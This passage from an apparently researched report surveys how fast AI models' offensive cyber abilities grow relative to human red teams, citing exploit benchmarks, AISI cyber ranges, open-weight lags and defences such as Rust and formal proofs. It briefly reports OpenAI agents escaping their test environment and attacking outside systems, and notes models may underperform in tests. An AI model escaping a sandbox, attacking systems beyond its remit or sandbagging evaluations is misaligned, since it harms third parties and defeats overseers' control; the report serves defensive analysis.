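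Attackers made millions of attempts after the announcement. About three weeks later, ITPro reported that only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, partly because the attack is much harder on a live system than in a demonstration. More may still come to light. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, warns in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months later, once investigators have finished.

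## How fast the gap grows

No published series seems to track the knowledge gap from one generation of models to the next. Researchers do publish trends in how many working exploits models produce, the estimated length of the tasks they can finish, how much human help they still need, and how soon free models catch up with the best ones. Models can improve quickly on all of these measures while the gap stays the same, because human testers also get better tools.

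### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

The sharpest published jump took about two months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Carlini and colleagues compared the two on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. Mozilla patched all of these flaws in the next version. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and in another 29 cases it gained control of a processor register but did not achieve a full exploit.

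A moderate gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise a model's success rate, so the newer model did not necessarily know ninety times as much. An exploit usually takes a series of steps, and one failure can ruin it. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will succeed about 0.6% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed about 60% of the time.

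Both models also started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found, so the experiment did not test their ability to find flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, and puts Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the earlier trend. However, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), it is unclear whether the model was ahead of trend at all in finding flaws.

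Getting better at building exploits can still widen the knowledge gap. Researchers had dismissed the type of flaw behind PHP2Shell as too hard to exploit, so an attacker who can exploit it gains an attack that the experts had ruled out.

A second test covered finding and exploiting vulnerabilities together. Anthropic regularly runs each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects, and grades the worst crash from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 150 to 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, all on fully patched programs.

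The size of the jump depends on the tier. Basic crashes a little more than doubled, while complete takeovers went from none to ten. An owner who cares only about takeovers would have seen no warning in the older models' scores, apart from one crash at tier 3. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for these capabilities, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer working on something else could therefore produce the next jump as well.

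Fuzzers test these projects continuously, so the ten takeovers are good evidence of attacks that fuzzers miss. They are weaker evidence of attacks that people would miss, because Anthropic didn't ask a human team to try the same 7,000 entry points.

### Doubling times

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimates time horizons for a set of self-contained hacking tasks. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

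In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

The drop in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 may overstate how much progress sped up. If both estimates start in late 2024, the horizon must have doubled one and a half to two times in the three months between them. That is possible, since several strong models came out that winter, but the two estimates may also cover different periods.

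Other estimates for the same years are close to the faster figure. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, recalls a June 2025 estimate of a doubling time of roughly 5 months, based on five benchmarks. A study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). For software engineering in general, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from data published by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. To check whether its own trend depended on a single model, AISI left out each model in turn and got figures between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

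The horizons are much less consistent than the doubling times. Peters put the best models of mid-2025 at six minutes for a 50% success rate, while Lyptus put Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at roughly three hours for the same rate. At one doubling every five months, six minutes would have grown to only about 18 minutes by February 2026. Much of the difference probably comes from the tests, because Peters's evaluations were single-shot and Lyptus gave each model two million tokens per task. A measured horizon is therefore not a reliable limit on what a model can do.

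AISI's set of tasks also became too easy. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth whenever AISI lifted the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

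### A network with no planted way in

AISI has since relied more on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In an early range called The Last Ones, an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take an expert roughly 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Both networks were undefended, and their designers had built in a route for the attacker to find.

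In December 2026, AISI reported results for Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says those two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, using attack paths the designers hadn't intentionally placed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

According to the technical report quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, combined what they learned across systems and built their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. Of all the trend data, this most closely matches the argument from breadth, that an attacker gains by connecting facts that different specialists know.

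AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges, but a model that can follow a planted route doesn't need to do original research. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the same network is better evidence that something changed between model generations.

A misconfigured router on the range also helped the models. It let them pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. A specialist security firm had helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its security architecture. The models still used a way in that these capable people hadn't intended, which is a small example of what a red team worries about. But a misconfigured router is a familiar problem, so the people who worked on the range probably missed it for lack of effort.

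AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, on a small network that had no human defenders watching it and lacked the cloud services most organisations use. It had also switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could break into any well-run company. But AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guide would have improved the scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

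### From assisted steps to long-audited code

Lbath and colleagues measure progress by how much of the work people still do. For each level of autonomy, they record the date of the first published evidence that a system reached it on real software. They count a level as reached only if most of the system's reports were correct.

| First evidence | What the system did when searching for flaws | Example |
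|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Carried out steps that a person specified | Writing test programs for a fuzzer |
| October 2024 | Planned the whole search, with a person to prepare targets or help when it got stuck | Zero-days that received CVE numbers |
| June 2025 | Searched a given target unattended | Companies judged 72% of 886 closed reports from the XBOW agent genuine |
| August 2025 | Did the same with an expert's accuracy | A system for Android apps, with 97% of its reported zero-days confirmed |
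| May 2026 | Did the same in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years | Mythos Preview |
| July 2026 | Chose its own targets | OpenAI agents that attacked outside systems during a test |

The June 2025 date is the least certain, because XBOW's staff reviewed the agent's reports before sending them. Without that case, the first unattended discovery was in August.

These dates show steady progress but no obvious acceleration. The first two rows are about nine months apart, the second and third are eight months apart, and eleven months passed between unattended discovery and its extension to long-audited code. The steps aren't equal in size, though, and an ability can exist for months before a paper reports it.

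Only the May 2026 milestone concerns flaws that people had missed. It shows that by then a model could find flaws that earlier testers had not recorded, but not what share of the model's findings were of this kind or whether that share has grown since. A system can also score well for accuracy by reporting only ordinary flaws.

### Growth in capability and growth in the gap

Suppose a model's reach, meaning the length of attack it can carry out, doubles every 4.7 months. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/4.7). A red team that matched the model at the start and then never learned anything or changed its tools would face a model with about 5.9 times the team's reach after one year and about 34 times after two.

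Few teams stand still for a year. Say that the team's tools improve at the same pace as the model but *L* months behind it. The ratio of the model's reach to the team's is then

2^(*t*/4.7) / 2^((*t* − *L*)/4.7) = 2^(*L*/4.7).

The time *t* cancels, so the ratio stays constant as both sides advance. It is about 1.8 for a team whose tools trail by four months and about 3.3 for one whose tools trail by eight.

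The ratio rises if the team falls further behind or if progress speeds up. A four-month lag gives a ratio of 1.4 when the doubling time is 8 months, and 1.8 if the doubling time falls to 4.7 months.

Calculating the knowledge gap, *w*, from reach requires a further assumption about how many attacks there are of each length. Both cases below assume that a model can carry out attacks up to about 17 hours long, which is ten doublings from one minute, and that only an attack's length can put it beyond the team. In the first case, each doubling of length adds the same number of attacks, so there are as many between one and two minutes as between eight and sixteen hours. In the second, the total number of attacks up to a given length doubles whenever the length does.

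| Team | Model's reach compared with the team's | *w* if each doubling adds the same number | *w* if the total doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools trail by 4 months | 1.8 times | 9% | 45% |
| Tools trail by 8 months | 3.3 times | 17% | 69% |
| No change for a year | 5.9 times | 26% | 83% |

The answer for a single team can differ by a factor of five between the columns, and nobody knows which column is more accurate. In the first case, *w* would shrink slowly for a trailing team, because the same lag is a smaller fraction of a longer range.

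Task length also doesn't measure novelty. In the museum, any of the locksmiths could have tested all sixty windows given a few weeks, but none of them would have thought of setting off the alarm in the café, which took seconds. A model whose horizon doubles may only have become better at long tasks that experts already know how to do.

A time horizon is poorly suited to detecting the second kind of attack. Each task needs a length in human working time, so a person must have solved it or understood it well enough to estimate how long a solution would take. An attack that depends on a fact no expert knows can't be assigned such a length, and the test's designers couldn't have included it anyway. Zero Energy partly avoids this problem because its designers didn't choose the route of attack.

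### How far testers' tools trail

Open-weight models give a rough idea of realistic lags. A red team may have to use them if its client forbids sending code to an outside company, or if the developer of the best closed model restricts access to it. The ratios again assume a doubling every 4.7 months.

| Measure | Lag behind the best closed models | Ratio of reach |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tasks, for GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 1.8 |
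| AISI's range The Last Ones, for GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | 2.8 |
| AISI's tests of models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | 2.4 to 4.4 |
| Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | 2.4 to 2.8 |
| Lbath and colleagues' set of twelve security benchmarks | 7.6 months | 3.1 |
| First documented unattended discovery in real software | 9.9 months | 4.3 |
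| The same with an expert's accuracy | 13.7 months | 7.5 |

The first three rows come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which concludes that the lag had narrowed to between 4 and 7 months by mid-2026. The fourth row comes from an October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Lags of 4 and 8 months are therefore reasonable for the illustration, though perhaps a little short for work on real software.

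The last two rows are upper limits, because a model may be able to do something long before anyone documents it. Lbath and colleagues note that the open-weight GLM-5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview.

The lag also varies with the difficulty of the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was still the best open-weight model yet at cyber tasks, but that it failed at the hardest levels of a test of building exploits for Chrome. A team that relies on open-weight models may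 therefore be furthest behind on the attacks that matter most against a hardened system.

Benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post about general ability, estimates that the lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. If that held for hacking, a measured lag of four months would really be almost eight. AISI uses its own tasks, which should reduce this problem. It also says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

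A team's own delay in adopting tools adds to the lag. If its tools trail by seven months and it takes three more to adopt each one, the total lag is ten months and the ratio rises from 2.8 to 4.4. The gap favours defenders when they have early access to the best closed model and the attacker has only open-weight ones, which is why AISI describes the open-weight lag as preparation time.

### Reasons for jumps and for slowing

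A sudden jump can be a one-off gain or a lasting increase in pace. A one-off gain moves models ahead of the old trend but leaves the pace unchanged. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead and progress then returned to one doubling every 4.7 months, models would stay at about 2.8 times the old trend line. A team with a fixed lag would face a larger ratio only until its own tools made the same jump. With a lasting increase in pace, the ratio would stay larger.

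Both have plausible precedents. Epoch AI finds that its index of general ability has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The newer version of Mythos Preview that solved both of AISI's early ranges was a later stage of the same model, so a jump can happen without a new release.

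Forecasters have recently underestimated how fast models improve. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, said the range had been expected to hold until the following year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*. He also said that AI now helps to improve the models, which is a reason to expect faster growth. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports AISI's statement that there is "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow. That fairly describes the data, but the trend before a slowdown would look the same.

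The best-developed forecast of a slowdown is about the number of flaws, not the skill of the models. The number of CVE records that credit an AI system grew 8.8-fold a year between July 2025 and September 2026, though the true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 15. Lbath and colleagues sketch a scenario in which this surge peaks when three practitioners expect it to end, and the number of findings then halves every 10 to 24 months. They base the decline on what happened after fuzzing and security audits first became common. Part of the surge looks like a backlog. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. It also reports that Anthropic's partners had been searching with the model before its public release.

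If models started finding fewer flaws, that wouldn't show that the gap had closed, because they might only have run out of flaws they could find, as OpenBSD's auditors once did.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, because that is what happened with fuzzers. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws faster, but they also became a routine part of how developers check their own code. They think attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. The comparison with fuzzers is reasonable for flaws in source code, which the owner can search as thoroughly as anyone. It is less convincing for a large network, where the owner may not know everything that is connected.

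Attacks that depend on physical effects will probably spread more slowly than the doubling times suggest. A model can test an idea about software thousands of times a day on rented computers, but Thompson's search for a tone circuit took weeks because each trial on the chip lasted five seconds. Unrecognisable attacks also seem most likely in hardware, so that part of the gap may grow more slowly than the rest.

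### A direct measurement

An institute could measure how fast the gap grows by having people and several generations of models attack the same set of unpublished, hardened systems. The human team would go first, without a model, and get extra time at the end to find attacks it had missed for lack of effort. Each model would then attack identical copies of the systems. The institute would run every attack to confirm that it works and set aside those the human team had also found.

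For each remaining attack, the team would try again with the missing facts mixed into a large folder of other documents. If the team succeeded only with the folder, or still failed, the attack would count towards that model's *w*.

Developers can keep old models running, so the institute could measure the trend in a single experiment instead of waiting years. It could compare *w* for models from early 2025, early 2026 and today against one human team. A second team of similar skill, using models four or eight months old, would show whether the gap stays steady when humans have older models to help them. AISI has already done a small part of this by running three models on Zero Energy.

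The main obstacle is the number of attacks required. If 20 of a model's 100 confirmed attacks lay outside the team's search space, the 95% interval for *w* would run from about 13% to 29%. The institute would need about 290 independent attacks from each model to detect a rise from 20% to 30% between two generations with reasonable confidence. A range like Zero Energy, where a run ends once the model reaches a single goal, yields only a few.

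## Testers who use models, and defences that need no list of attacks

The most direct way to address the worry is to give the red team the same model that an attacker might use. The team can then try any attack the model suggests, including ones its members would not have thought of. The team can still miss attacks that an attacker finds with the same model, because each run produces only part of what the model can find. The attacks the team does find will also keep working until someone fixes the flaws behind them.

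### What a model adds to the search

Lbath and colleagues report that Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft shipped many times more security fixes after scanning their own code with models. All three had tested this code for years, so the scans evidently found many flaws that their staff and older tools had missed. But the number of fixes doesn't show how many flaws remain, and the companies may also have put more people on the work, which could explain part of the increase.

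In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, competitors' automatic systems had to find, prove and patch flaws in open-source software. The organisers planted flaws so that they could score the results. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports that the systems found most of the planted flaws and also 18 real ones. The real flaws are better evidence of a wider search than the planted ones, because the organisers had not put them there to be found.

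In a harder test, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 12 Windows components without source code, in the compiled form that customers receive. Each agent had a tool for translating the machine instructions into something more readable, a debugger and an isolated computer that it could crash. Nobody told it where to look. A report counted only if the researchers' system could reproduce the crash on a fresh machine. The agents found flaws in all 12 components, and 146 of them were still present in a version of Windows released nine months later. The experiments cost $53,500 in model use, which would pay a professional for about 22 weeks at the $60 an hour used earlier.

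The best models also kept finding new flaws through the end of their budgets. GPT-6 Sol found 22 new flaws in the second third of its budget and 43 in the last third. Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept submitting reports in the last third but found only one and two new flaws. A red team using either of these two models might have concluded that the software had few flaws left.

A team with a weaker model can partly compensate by preparing better. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one that came with a map of how the program's functions call each other. The detailed prompt and map raised the yield, weighted by severity, by 86% for a small model and 36% for a mid-sized one, but by only 2% for the strongest of the four models they tested.

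None of these studies compared a red team that had a model with an equally skilled team that didn't. They show that models find flaws that earlier testing missed, but not how much a model narrows a particular team's knowledge gap.

### Whether copies of a model miss the same flaws

If a model misses a flaw by chance, another run may find it, but even a thousand more runs may not help if the model has a blind spot.

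Chance plays a large part in what a scan finds. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans with a small OpenAI model. Each scan produced between 125 and 147 findings, and together they produced 243 distinct findings. Of these, 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in just one. On average, each scan produced 5.5 findings that the other nine missed. By the reasoning behind the Good–Turing estimate, an attacker who ran the same scan once more could expect about five findings that the defender's ten scans had missed, or about 4% of the attacker's total. Some of these would be false alarms, but the attacker wouldn't need to know anything the defender didn't in order to find them.

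Results may vary most between runs for flaws that other tools overlook. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a security vendor's study, 85% of the model findings that matched the vendor's conventional scanner appeared in all five identical runs. Half of the findings that didn't match appeared in only one run. Many of these single-run findings may have been wrong, since random mistakes are also unlikely to recur.

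Engineers studied shared blind spots long before language models existed. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 students at two universities independently wrote the same program, which decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students' programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. A majority vote among three such programs would therefore be less reliable than if they failed independently.

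In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that used models from several companies. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test, and the researchers ran these programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

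Much of the overlap came from one mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that covers them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages.

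Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 failed on an average of about 416 inputs, and none failed on more than 419. Such similar totals suggest that voting removed the programs' individual errors but left the one they shared.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the benefit of voting remains despite these overlaps, using programs that twelve models had written for 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. For example, if voting among independent programs would raise the success rate from 80% to 90%, real voting would raise it to only 84.3%. With five programs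 the figure was 44%, so adding versions hardly helped. With three programs from the same model, it was only 27%.

Changing the prompt style made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest the problem allowed. This is a bad sign for security, because attackers choose extreme inputs on purpose, as in the FFmpeg attack that needed tens of thousands of slices. But most of the twelve models were small or old, and writing a correct program is a different task from finding a flaw in someone else's. So the 0.43 is evidence that models share blind spots, but a red team can't use it to estimate how much its own models' blind spots overlap.

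In *HoF-Bench* (2026), Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues at AISLE directly tested how well models find flaws, using 95 published flaws that the company's own system had already found. Ten smaller models were told which files to examine and made four attempts each. In the better of two set-ups, all ten missed the same 11 flaws, nine of which were in code written in C. The median model found 31% of the 45 flaws in C. If each model had found a random 31%, together they would have missed only about one (45 × 0.69¹⁰ ≈ 1.1).

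Some of this overlap must arise because certain flaws are hard for everyone to find, but a red team would miss them whatever the reason. AISLE's system had found all 95, so AI was capable of finding them. This also means the study provides no evidence about flaws that every AI system misses.

Using different models helped a little. One attempt by each of the four best models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four attempts by the best model alone. It could also be cheaper, since twelve attempts split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while the best model's four attempts cost $128.

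The differences were larger when the researchers didn't start from a list of flaws that one system had found. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and software on a program whose flaws weren't yet public, and confirmed 265 flaws. The most productive combination found 60% of them in two runs, and 14% were found by only one model. In the Windows study, Kim and colleagues looked at 110 cases in which a model had found a previously unknown flaw. In 77 of them, another model had already examined the same function but never reported a flaw there, either because it missed the flaw or because it couldn't use it to cause a crash.

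A red team should therefore get more from several different models than from many copies of one. It should also include people for the same reason, since a person chose where to look in one of the PHP investigations. A model may also do less in a test than it can, so its failure to find an attack doesn't prove that it is unable to.

### Checking and fixing what models find

An attacker can still exploit a flaw that the team has listed but not fixed. People have to confirm each report, prepare a fix that doesn't break the software and get users to install it. Lbath and colleagues compared how often reports from different programmes led to fixes.

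| Programme | How it reports flaws | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Fuzzing built into the project's own work | 23,907 | 71% |
| Google's Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Curated | 376 | 93% |
| Google's Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, for the Linux kernel, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
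| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, without that review | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

Developers fixed 58% to 94% of the curated reports but 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk. The problem is older than language models, since the syzbot figure covers 2019 to 2023 and comes from a fuzzer. The programmes differ in their targets, the severity of their findings and how long developers have had to respond, so curation probably explains only part of the difference. Comparing the two Anthropic rows is fairer, but the reviewed reports may have been more serious or older.

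Automatic checks can save some work. The judging system in the Windows study replayed every reported crash and rejected all 30 reports that paired a real crash with a wrong explanation. But it accepted only flaws that crash the machine, so it would have rejected a flaw that leaks data without causing a crash. Without such a check, people have much more to read. In AISLE's study, models produced 3.4 to 4.1 distinct findings for every known flaw they rediscovered, and the researchers didn't determine how many of the other findings were real.

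An owner that scans its own code avoids part of this problem, because the people who receive the reports can also change the software. Models can help write the fixes too. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers merged 69% of the patches from one programme. But fixing a flaw properly is hard even for people. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

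Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Mythos Preview turned public fixes for browsers into working exploits within hours, while Verizon reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. A red team that finds a thousand flaws may therefore make users who are slow to install the fixes less safe for a while.

### Defences that work against unforeseen attacks

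Some software defences rely on a few assumptions about the system instead of a list of attacks. An unforeseen attack can succeed only by breaking one of those assumptions or by causing a kind of harm the defence doesn't cover.

Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent most memory errors by checking that each access stays within the data it is meant for and that the program hasn't already released that memory for another use. If FFmpeg's video code had been written in ordinary Rust, the program would have stopped with an error when it tried to write outside its memory, even if nobody had foreseen what happens at slice 65,535. An attacker could still have crashed the program, but that is usually much less harmful than taking control of it.

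Memory-safe languages are the only defence for which Lbath and colleagues consider the evidence strong. As Google moved new Android code to these languages, the share of memory errors among the platform's vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. The number of memory errors very probably fell too, because if it had stayed the same, all other flaws would have had to increase more than twelvefold to reduce the share that much.

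The evidence mostly concerns new code, and much old C code remains. So far, models have translated C programs of at most a few thousand lines into safe Rust. The defence also does not prevent logic errors, such as the faulty login rule that criminals tried to exploit in 2026.

It also assumes that the checks apply everywhere, but memory-safe languages let programmers switch them off for short stretches of code, and software that controls hardware has to do so. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory error in one such stretch of a virtual machine monitor, a program that lets several customers' systems share one physical computer without access to each other. The error let a hostile customer's system write into the monitor's memory, though the model couldn't turn this into a working takeover. Hardware faults such as Rowhammer can also change memory even when the code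 follows every rule of the language.

Removing code also removes its flaws, so an attacker can't use them, however clever the attack. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, researchers built operating system kernels without the parts a particular machine didn't need, which cut the code open to attack by 50% to 85%. More recently, Anthropic used a model to remove a fifth of the code that outsiders can reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access.

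These figures measure how much code was removed, not how many flaws. Removing a fifth of the code removes a fifth of the flaws only if the flaws are spread evenly, and rarely used code may have more than its share because fewer people have examined it. An unforeseen attack can still exploit a flaw in the remaining code, which has to include the parts people use.

Designers who use compartments assume that an attacker will get in somewhere, and try to limit the damage. Chrome's Site Isolation keeps pages from different websites in separate processes. If a hostile page takes over its process, the passwords and messages from other sites should be in the memory of other processes. Lbath and colleagues cite an evaluation in which this design covered 94 reported bugs that had let one site access another's data. New reports of such bugs fell from nine to two in six months, though these counts are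 small and depend on what bug hunters choose to look for.

The walls between compartments are software and can have flaws. Carlini and colleagues describe a browser exploit in which Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside companies in July 2026 had also used an unknown flaw to leave their test environment. Compartments on the same processor may also share a cache, which exposes them to cache-timing attacks.

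Formal proof comes closest to replacing the list of attacks. The prover states a property, such as "this function never crashes", and shows mathematically that it holds for every input in a given range. Such proofs have always been slow to produce, but models may change that. Anthropic reports using models to prove that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries cannot crash on inputs up to a certain size. Lbath and colleagues consider this evidence weak because it comes from one vendor and shows that the proofs exist, not that attackers succeeded less often.

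The size limit could matter a lot. A proof covering FFmpeg video frames with up to 1,000 slices would have been valid, but it would not have ruled out the flaw at slice 65,535. Most failures of verified systems have also occurred where they connect to unverified software.

The most serious risk is an attack that uses something the proof leaves out. Suppose someone proves that a password checker accepts the right password and rejects every other. If the checker takes slightly longer when the first letters are right, an attacker can use this side channel to work out the password one letter at a time. The proof is still valid because it doesn't cover timing. The protected cache that AutoCAT defeated had a formal analysis with a similar omission.

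A prover can add timing to the model and require the checker to take the same time for every password. The prover would have to do the same for power use and radio emissions, and someone has to think of each one. A list of such effects should be much shorter than a list of attacks, but the people who write it may lack the same obscure knowledge of hardware that a red team lacks.

Lbath and colleagues graded 15 defences and found no test of any of them against an attacker using a language model. This gap matters less for memory-safe languages and proofs, because a check that blocks a bad write blocks it whoever the attacker is. It matters more for compartments, because their measured benefit depends on how hard people have found it to chain several flaws together, and models are getting better at chaining them. A useful test would give a model two copies of the same system, one with the defence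 and one without, and compare how often its attacks succeed and how much they cost.
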